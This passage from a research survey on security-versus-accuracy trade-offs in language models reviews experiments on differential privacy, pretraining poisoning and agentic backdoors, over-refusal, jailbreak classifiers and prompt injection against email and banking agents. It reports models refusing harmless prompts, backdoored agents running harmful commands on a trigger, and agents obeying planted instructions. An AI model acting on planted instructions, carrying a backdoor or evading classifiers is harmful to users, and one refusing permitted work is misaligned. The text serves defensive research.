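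Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by four to five points, and private fine-tuning lost most of that gain. The differences between private and ordinary fine-tuning were all statistically significant except for AI articles at ε = 16. On articles that GPT-J had seen before fine-tuning, privacy made no significant difference. The private models' lower scores therefore seem to come from learning few new facts rather than forgetting old ones. The models still wrote complete articles, but filled the gaps in their knowledge with false claims.

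FactScore relies on another language model's judgment, so Ramesh and colleagues also had five computer science graduate students rate claims from 30 AI-generated articles. In 15 of these, both the ordinary model and the private one (ε = 16) had scored at least 50% on FactScore. For those articles, the students' average truth rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 for the ordinary model and 0.43 for the private one. The real articles supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of the private one's. For the other 15, where both models had scored below 50%, the average truth ratings were almost equal, at 0.18 and 0.17. The students often disagreed with FactScore about individual claims, but they also found the private model less reliable.

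VaultGemma also makes more false statements than ordinary models. It scored 43.2 on the AI articles and 39.5 on the science articles, compared with 51.9 and 50.4 for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which learned from the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters, scored 49.4 and 50.3. GPT-2 scored 39.1 on the science articles, about the same as VaultGemma, although its training ended before any of those articles were written.

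A likely reason is that noise makes a model less sure of the next word. The privately fine-tuned models spread their probability over more possible next words, some of which lead to false claims. In a toy model that only learned which word follows which, more noise steadily increased the share of false sentences.

Ramesh and colleagues then tested how often a fact must appear in the training data before a private model learns it. They invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and repeated them at different rates while GPT-2 went through its training data 15 times. Without privacy, one appearance per pass was enough. At ε = 30, the model needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned no facts even with 60. These thresholds don't hold for every model, because VaultGemma learned some trivia at ε = 2. A small dataset needs more noise for the same guarantee,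 so a model trained privately at a hospital with few records may do worse than VaultGemma did.

The study did not train private models to decline questions they can't answer correctly. Such training might replace many of the false statements with refusals, but it would not supply the missing facts, so accuracy would still be lower than after ordinary training.

### Whether scale dilutes poison

Since private training limits the influence of each document, it should also hinder data poisoning somewhat. But the guarantee weakens with every document an attacker adds. In an ordinarily trained model, 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, and at ε = 2 the bound for that many is e⁵⁰⁰, which is too weak to rule out such an attack.

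Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on either half or double that amount. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

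The measure of success was the increase in perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 means the text is noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference that had no clear effect on the attack.

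The same pattern appeared when the backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only if they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly reduced the attack success rate. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned examples.

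Feldman's theory suggests another reason. No clean document contains the trigger, so the clean data contain no counterexamples to the poisoned documents, and an accurate model has to memorise rare examples like these.

The lower bounds on averaging do not predict this result. They depend on the share of liars, so they would shrink as the clean data grew. But they concern how far liars can move an average, and a backdoor can leave the model's behaviour unchanged on nearly all inputs. Hoang's theorem concerns full control of a linear model, which is a much more ambitious attack. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it guarantees control once there is about one poisoned example for every 8,800 honest ones. In the largest models of Souly and colleagues, only about one training token in 600,000 was poisoned, so a backdoor evidently requires a far smaller share of poisoned data than full control.

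### Backdoors that must survive later training

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the safety training that developers normally add. In their German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous case. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned. They then used three further stages of clean training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poisoning was meant to make an agent run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. They counted an attack on a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

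When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the backdoor survived all three stages. For one type of trigger, the success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. For another, it was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. All three models had the same amount of clean text, so the increase came from the size of the model. Clean training does not reliably remove such a backdoor, and larger models may be more vulnerable.

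At lower rates of poisoning, the agents rarely obeyed the trigger. Hu and colleagues tested these rates only in the largest model, with the less effective type of trigger. The attack worked on 0.8% of prompts when 0.01% of the text was poisoned, and on 1.4% when 0.0005% was poisoned. Each figure comes from a single training run, which probably explains why less poison appeared to work better. The lower rate still meant 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. A few hundred documents may therefore not be enough to teach a complicated behaviour that has to survive later training. Even so, a success rate of 1.4% would be serious in an agent with millions of users.

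In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran fine-tuning experiments with a subtler kind of poison, which shifts a model's opinions. They found that the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned documents, so adding clean data does dilute this poison. The evidence that scale fails to protect a model is strong for simple backdoors, but it does not extend to all poisoning.

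### How poison affects ordinary accuracy

A backdoored model can be just as accurate as a clean one. Before agent training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and their clean model scored 58.3%. Souly and colleagues' poisoned fine-tuned models also did about as well as unpoisoned ones. A developer who looks only at benchmark scores would not notice the attack, and customers would have no reason to prefer the clean model.

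Larger amounts of poison do lower accuracy. In the experiments behind *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, which used models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly

increase ≈ C · pᵃ

where p is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are fitted numbers. The simplest theory predicts that a is 2. A model trained on clean data sits at the bottom of a valley in the loss, where small movements hardly matter. Poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to p, so the loss rises with p². A tenth as much poison would then do a hundredth of the damage.

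The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and the paper explains how this could happen when rare examples carry much of the information. In its simplified model, which is a form of linear regression, the developer cuts every extreme value down to a limit τ. When there are few examples for each parameter, the total damage is about

Kτ^(−q) + Cpτ²

Here K and C are constants, and a smaller q means extreme values are more common. The first term is the useful information lost by cutting extreme values, and the second is the harm from poison that stays below the limit. The best choice of τ makes the damage proportional to p^(q/(q+2)). For q = 2 this is the square root of p, so reducing the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage only tenfold. With many examples per parameter, clean data outweigh the poison more easily, and for q = 2 the damage is proportional to p.

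The first term remains even if nobody has poisoned the data. A developer who cuts extreme values as a precaution loses some accuracy, and loses more if the limit is lower. This is a trade-off between security and accuracy, but the proof covers only one defence in a simplified model. The paper's argument that language models behave similarly rests on assumptions that it leaves to future work.

### Whether removing poison costs accuracy

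The experiments with 250 poisoned documents support the finding that scale does not dilute a backdoor, but not the claim that removing poison must reduce accuracy. Deleting those documents would presumably leave the model's accuracy unchanged, because the model learned nothing useful from them. Any loss would come from the clean documents that a developer discards while looking for the poisoned ones.

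Existing filters are bad at telling poisoned text from clean text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the filters that developers commonly use to clean web text kept three published types of poison about as often as matching clean text, with a difference of at most 6.4 percentage points. One widely used quality filter would have kept 42.6% of the text in Poison Fountain, a collection of poisoned text, but only 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. Poisoned text can pass such filters by looking well written.

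*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three tools designed to spot unusual text on fine-tuning data in which about 2% of examples were poisoned. Each tool was set to flag 2% of the examples, and most configurations found no poison. Draganov and colleagues report that filters which caught every example of a standard poison caught at most 6% of their subtler kind, and wrongly flagged 3.6% to 7.8% of clean examples. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) presents a method for tracing text injected into web pages through crawling and filtering. Hu and colleagues report that it found such text can get through realistic pipelines.

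A filter can still make an attack harder. If a backdoor takes 250 documents, the attacker has to plant 266 when the filter catches 6% of them and 25,000 when it catches 99%. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would have to catch nearly everything, and they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before it runs them.

The figures for wrongly flagged text are only a rough guide to the effect on accuracy. Souly and colleagues trained their largest models on 260 billion tokens, equivalent to 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A filter that wrongly removed 5% would discard 13 million clean documents while trying to catch 250 poisoned ones. Losing a random 5% of the text would normally make little difference to accuracy, and a developer could often replace it. Accuracy would suffer more if the filter mostly removed documents on subjects that few people write about.

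Researchers have directly measured how much accuracy small image classifiers lose when a backdoor is removed after training. They usually compare a poisoned model's accuracy on clean data before and after a defence, but Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found in *TARE* that this comparison is misleading. For three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, a standard test of such defences, a configuration error left the poisoned models undertrained. Many defences involve extra training, so they appeared to improve these models' accuracy.

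Xu and colleagues therefore applied each defence to a nearly identical model without a working backdoor, which shows how much accuracy a healthy model loses to the defence. For one of the misconfigured attacks, correcting the error turned an average gain of 1.84 points into a loss of 0.78. In a comparison of eight defences on CIFAR-10, seven lowered the healthy model's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined most of the models.

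Fine-tuning on clean images reduced accuracy the least, by 0.13 points, and removed the backdoor in all 11 runs. In a different set-up, however, it succeeded in only one run out of eight, so it is not dependable. A defence that deletes some of a network's units and then retrains it reduced accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training images, and by 0.28 points with all of them. Most of that loss therefore came from a shortage of clean data, and a developer with enough trusted data could avoid it.

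## Experiments with language models that must refuse harmful requests

A language model trained on clean data can still help someone make a weapon. Developers therefore train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and some also run a separate program that blocks dangerous prompts and answers.

The defences can have three drawbacks. One is over-refusal, measured as the share of harmless prompts that a model declines. Another is weaker reasoning, measured by lower scores on maths, science and coding tests. The third is extra computing or delay, usually given as a percentage of the computing or time the model needs without the defence.

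### Refusing harmless requests

Ordinary benchmarks miss over-refusal because few of their questions sound dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that add protective text to the prompt. With either one, the model refused less than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions. The paper also used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. On XSTest, the model refused 12% of prompts without a defence, and the two defences raised that rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

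Safety training can have a much larger effect. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares an older Meta model, Llama 2 7B, with three versions trained further against jailbreaks. The attack success rate is the average over six attacks.

| Version | Attack success rate | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | General test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 72% | 58.5 |
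| Method 1 | 2.2% | 30% | 57.0 |
| Method 2 | 8.8% | 20% | 59.2 |
| Method 3 | 1.3% | 10% | 54.9 |

A developer who looked only at the general test score would think that securing the model had almost no downside. The comparison also shows that over-refusal does not always make a model more secure. Method 2 answered fewer harmless prompts than Method 1 but let through four times as many attacks. It raised the success rate of one class of attack, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, from 11% to 31%.

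Models from different developers vary just as widely. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. These are five of the models on the OR-Bench benchmark.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | Harmless prompts refused |
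|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata 7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can refuse nearly all openly harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. Llama refused to help a user set up a website for debatable content about free speech, apparently because of how the request was worded. But the benchmarks use fixed prompts, and Qwen might do much worse against someone searching for a jailbreak that works on it. The two language models that graded the answers also differed considerably in which ones they labeled harmful.

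### Whether larger models are more secure

If security improved automatically with capability, a developer who cared only about accuracy would improve security too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in the models of the time. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard benchmarks into a single capability score, weighting the benchmarks so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark followed their ranking on capability.

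The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. A developer who has only made a model more capable could advertise its higher scores on these tests as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a contrasting result from the same analysis, that models trained with more computation resisted jailbreaks less well. This correlation does not show that scale was the cause, since developers may have trained large and small models differently.

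In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared models within two families to separate the effect of size from other differences. Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as recognising spam, where it is clear whether an attack has worked. The attacker tried to make the model change a correct answer by adding a short string of tokens, usually found by repeated search, to the input.

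Size alone made models harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack nearly always fooled the smallest Pythia model but fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In the only test with open-ended answers, larger Qwen models resisted jailbreaks better, but these models had already received safety training.

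Adversarial training was more reliable. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered inputs to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved, unlike that of the image classifiers on RobustBench. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more computation in total.

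They also compared the two sides' spending. Let D be the computation that the defender puts into adversarial training and A the computation the attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, the relationship was roughly

A ∝ Dˢ

with s below 1. If s were ½, a defender who spent four times as much would only force the attacker to spend twice as much. This favours the attacker, but the curves shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that attacking could eventually become more expensive than defending. The attacker in these experiments had to run a new search for every input, however, whereas a real attacker may find one jailbreak that works on many requests.

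The training also protected models of every size against a weaker type of search that they had not been trained on. It transferred less reliably when the attacker moved the string from the very end of the input. Large models kept most of their robustness when the string came slightly before the end, but no model reliably did when it came at the beginning.

Adversarial training can even improve models that score text, such as the reward models that grade a chatbot's answers during training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained scoring models on several kinds of altered text at once, which made them both more robust and better at their ordinary task. They note that similar training often makes chatbots less useful. One likely reason for the difference is that a scoring model cannot become more robust by refusing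 requests.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can let them write more, which takes more computing and time at every use but usually improves accuracy. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning also improves security. They gave two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more time to reason, without training them against the attacks used in the test.

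More reasoning helped when the rules were clear. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text, which the attacker filled with misleading examples. For any given attack length, enough reasoning brought the attacker's success rate close to zero.

Longer reasoning made little difference against an automated attacker that rephrased a harmful request after each failure. The attacker still succeeded quickly, often by removing the harmful intent. For example, it turned a question about concealing a dangerous plan into a general one about online privacy. Answering that question may not break any rule, so Zaremba and colleagues attribute the attacker's success to a mismatch between the grader's standard and the model's policy. Although more reasoning can help a model apply a rule, it cannot settle what an ambiguous rule requires.

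Longer reasoning made o1-preview roughly twice as hard to jailbreak, but it did not make jailbreaks rare. Forty testers attacked the model at five levels of reasoning without knowing which one they faced. They needed 11 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers tried each successful prompt at the other levels, it worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

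Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%, while another model's refusal rate for harmful requests stayed at around 70%.

The benefit reverses if attackers can read the reasoning. Suppose that each token has a probability of at least p of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it. The probability that at least one of L tokens does so is then at least

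1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is one in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning alone, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning got longer. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can take them from the reasoning even if the final answer is a refusal. Several commercial developers hide the reasoning, but attackers can sometimes reconstruct it with carefully written prompts.

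Reasoning is also of limited use to a model that misreads its input. In OpenAI's tests, altered images fooled a version of o1 about 46% of the time, and 39% of the time with the most reasoning. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that a model needs some training for robustness before extra reasoning can help. They told three models to ignore the text in an image, while an attacker altered the image to make the models repeat that text. The instruction made the attack easier on the model without adversarial training, made little difference to the one with some, and made the attack much harder on the one with a lot.

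This suggests that a little adversarial training could help. McDonald and colleagues took a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model that gained little robustness from longer reasoning, and gave only its image-processing part a light round of adversarial training. Longer reasoning then made the model considerably more robust. A small amount of extra training can thus increase the security that a developer gets from computing already used for accuracy.

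### The safety tax

Training a reasoning model to refuse can make it worse at reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open model that others had made by training an ordinary chatbot to reason. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two versions of this dataset, one with short, fixed reasoning before each refusal and one with long reasoning. Their reasoning score is the model's average on three maths and science tests.

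| Stage | Reasoning score | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Plus refusals with short reasoning | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Plus refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more accurate but far less safe. Further training on refusals with short reasoning removed nearly all the harmful answers, but reduced the model's reasoning accuracy to below its level before reasoning training. Training on refusals with long reasoning instead lowered accuracy by only 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers.

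The size of the loss varied between models. On graduate-level science questions, long-reasoning refusals lowered a DeepSeek model's score by 1 point, but they also reduced its harmful answers only slightly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer, so a gain in security cannot explain its loss.

Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems "unavoidable", but only for this sequence of training. Their safety data contained only refusals, so it gave the model no practice at solving problems, and the short version of the data also taught it to think briefly. They tested the model on plain harmful questions rather than jailbreaks. Reasoning ability and safety can coexist, since the three safest of the 32 models compared in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) were all reasoning models. That study also found that distillation, in which a model learns from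 another model's outputs, may weaken safety.

Later researchers have tried to remove the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes methods that build better safety examples or freeze the parameters most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the methods it reviews still leave a slight loss.

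Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, go further and claim to have eliminated it. They train on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, they calculate the direction s that would most improve safety and the direction r that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that s · r is negative, they replace s with

s′ = s − (s · r / ‖r‖²) r

This removes the part of s that points against r. For example, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−3, 4), then s′ is (0, 4). A small enough step along s′ does not harm reasoning on the training problems, but larger steps can.

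The next table shows results for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. The safety score is the average share of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, that the model handled safely on two benchmarks. Over-refusal is the average on three sets of harmless prompts. SafeChain and STAR-1 are earlier training methods.

| Version | Safety | Over-refusal | Reasoning and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
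| Original | 51.7% | 4.7% | 65.5% |
| SafeChain | 59.3% | 2.0% | – |
| STAR-1 | 94.3% | 35.0% | 61.5% |
| SAVeR² | 99.0% | 47.7% | 64.8% |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts added | 96.1% | 22.3% | – |

SAVeR² nearly doubled the safety score while the average for reasoning and knowledge fell by less than a point. But one of the two coding scores in that average fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters scored slightly higher on average after the training.

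Over-refusal was the larger problem. The version that kept its reasoning score refused almost half of the harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced this to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate, and lowered the safety score by 3 points. Sun and colleagues have shown that much of the loss of reasoning was only a current trade-off. But a wrongly refused request is an unfinished task, so they have not eliminated the overall loss of accuracy.

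### Separate classifiers

A developer can leave the chatbot unchanged and have another model, called a classifier, check the conversation. The theorem of Wolf, Avnery and colleagues on unavoidable jailbreaks does not cover this kind of defence. The classifier scores each prompt or answer on how harmful it seems, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations.

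In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe such a system at Anthropic. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution, and had a language model generate examples from it to train two classifiers. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it midway.

The prototype was secure but unusable. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

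Sharma and colleagues then listed more permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. In automated tests, the new version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the chatbot. Part of the improvement came from narrowing the task to chemical weapons alone. With the prototype's broader constitution, the new method refused about 1.74% of traffic. Human attackers did not test the new version as they had the prototype.

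In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the drawbacks further. Attackers had learned to split a forbidden question into innocent pieces, or to have the chatbot answer in code words that made sense only alongside the question. An "exchange classifier" catches more of these attacks by reading the answer together with the question, but it takes more computing. To reduce this, the next version used a classifier that needs less computing to screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a better one.

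The final version replaces the low-compute classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot has already calculated while writing its answer. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. Here a serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

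| Version | Computing, relative to the first | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last version adds less than 1% to the computing required, assuming the first version added about as much as the 2025 system. The defence does not change the chatbot's parameters, so it should not affect performance on conversations it lets through. For this threat, much of the prototype's apparent trade-off with accuracy came from its early design, and engineers removed that part within about a year.

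The evidence that security also improved is weaker. At the first version's rate, testers would have found about four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The protected chatbot and the rules for rewards also changed between tests. Experts working outside the reward programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version.

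A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising techniques to harmless science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Attackers thus face a trade-off between evading the classifier and getting accurate help, though the gap between the two scores suggests that better disguises would reduce accuracy less.

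A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for a few users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased wrongful refusals more for questions about chemistry than for other questions. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry and all the refusals occurred in those conversations, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused 5% of chemistry conversations.

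## Experiments with agents that read untrusted text

A chatbot mostly reads what its user types, while an agent also reads emails, web pages and files. An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that send a message, pay a bill or book a hotel. Strangers write much of the outside text an agent reads, so they can attempt prompt injection.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give the example of an employee who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email in the inbox tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and send the top email to an outside address.

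An ordinary agent works in a loop. A program gives the model the conversation so far, the model requests a tool call, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. Once the assistant opens the inbox, the conversation contains both the employee's request and the planted instruction, and the program joins them into a single string of text. Labels in the string show which part came from the user and which from a tool, but nothing forces the model to treat the two parts differently. If the model follows the planted instruction, it requests a call that sends the email to the outsider, and the program runs it.

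### The AgentDojo test

Most of the experiments below use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test that simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved as a file, and each setting has its own attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 attack cases. Ordinary code checks the simulated inbox or bank account afterwards, because a planted instruction might also fool a language model acting as judge.

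The test produces three scores. The first is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. The second is the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task under attack, with no harmful side effects. The third is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

A low attack success rate doesn't by itself show that an agent is secure, since an agent that does nothing scores 0%. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, possibly because weaker models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

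They also tested a simple defence, the tool filter. Before reading any outside text, the model chooses the tools it needs, and the program disables the rest. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The filter would not help the employee, however, because the assistant needs the email tool to write to the manager and could use the same tool to write to the outsider. In 17% of the attack cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

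### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Some defences train the model to distinguish instructions from data. *StruQ* (2024) puts the user's request and the outside text into separate marked sections and trains the model to obey only the first. *SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of answers. If the user asks for an omelette recipe and the outside text contains a question about the origins of yoga, training makes the recipe more likely and the answer about yoga less likely.

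*StruQ* reported a minimal effect on usefulness, and *SecAlign* a negligible one. But Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), several of whom had developed SecAlign, later found a large loss in agents. In *Meta-SecAlign*, they applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, and the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed when there was no attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training examples had always put the planted instruction at the end, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's first step, that is the user's request. When a user asked a model trained this way to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty answer.

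Chen and colleagues put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the outside text, and they trained the model on its own earlier answers instead of an older model's. Either change alone left completion at 15.5%. The table shows the results with both changes, a combination they call Meta-SecAlign.

| Model | Tasks completed without attack: before / after | Attack success rate: before / after |
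|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% / 84.5% | 14.7% / 1.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.3% / 42.3% | 3.4% / 0.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 89.7% / 87.6% | 26.7% / 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.7% / 54.6% | 4.9% / 1.2% |

The large gain for Llama 3.3 is unusual. Before the training, that model often produced no usable tool call or repeated the same calls, and Chen and colleagues do not know why the training fixed this. The other three models lost only one or two percentage points. Better training examples therefore removed most of SecAlign's loss, so that part was a current trade-off. The training also made Llama 3.3 better at rewording commands without carrying them out, raising its success rate from 19.8% to 78.9%.

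The result is weaker on security than on accuracy. The attacks in the table use fixed wording. On a simpler test with no tools, fixed attacks succeeded against the trained Llama 3.3 only 0.5% of the time, but an adaptive attack that used the model's gradients to search for effective wording succeeded 47.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues add that other adaptive attacks also work and that prompt injection "is not solved". Trained defences therefore preserve nearly all of a model's accuracy but do not guarantee security against a determined attacker.

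### Separating planning from reading

The other family of defences assumes that an attacker can fool the model and limits the harm that follows. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, and accepts that such agents cannot do arbitrary tasks.

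In the strictest design, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot built this way could send customers a link to their last order but could not discuss what the order contained. A looser design suits an agent that collects invoices. A separate copy of the model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at worst be wrongly included among the invoices.

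Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that an email assistant commit to a plan before it reads anything. They expect this to rule out few useful tasks, because an email's contents should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. The planted email could not add a step to the plan, but it could still change the summary.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2025, adds rules about where data may go. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. It would handle the employee's request as follows:

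1. A planning model reads only the request and writes a short program, which finds the project emails, summarises them and sends the summary to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To get the summary, the interpreter gives the emails to a second model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never reads.
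4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and the people who may read it. The summary inherits the tags of the emails.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

The planted instruction reaches only the second model, which cannot send anything. The program never emails the outsider, and the instruction cannot change the program.

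The first three steps do not stop an attacker from changing the data. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program looks up Bob's email address in a Slack channel and sends Bob a message. If an attacker has posted a false address there, the program runs as planned but sends the message to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar leak, in which planted text makes the second model copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends.

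The tags and the policy can stop these attacks. Because Bob's address came from an untrusted source, the policy can block anything from being sent to it. But the policy also blocks sending when the address really is Bob's.

### Tasks that CaMeL cannot do

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how many tasks CaMeL loses this way. They ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With the policy checks on, it completed 18 of 48 runs, or 37.5%, about half as many as with the checks off. The checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but separating planning from reading had already blocked most of them. When the plan contained the tools the attacker needed, CaMeL without policy checks resisted 138 of 141 attacks with one of the models.

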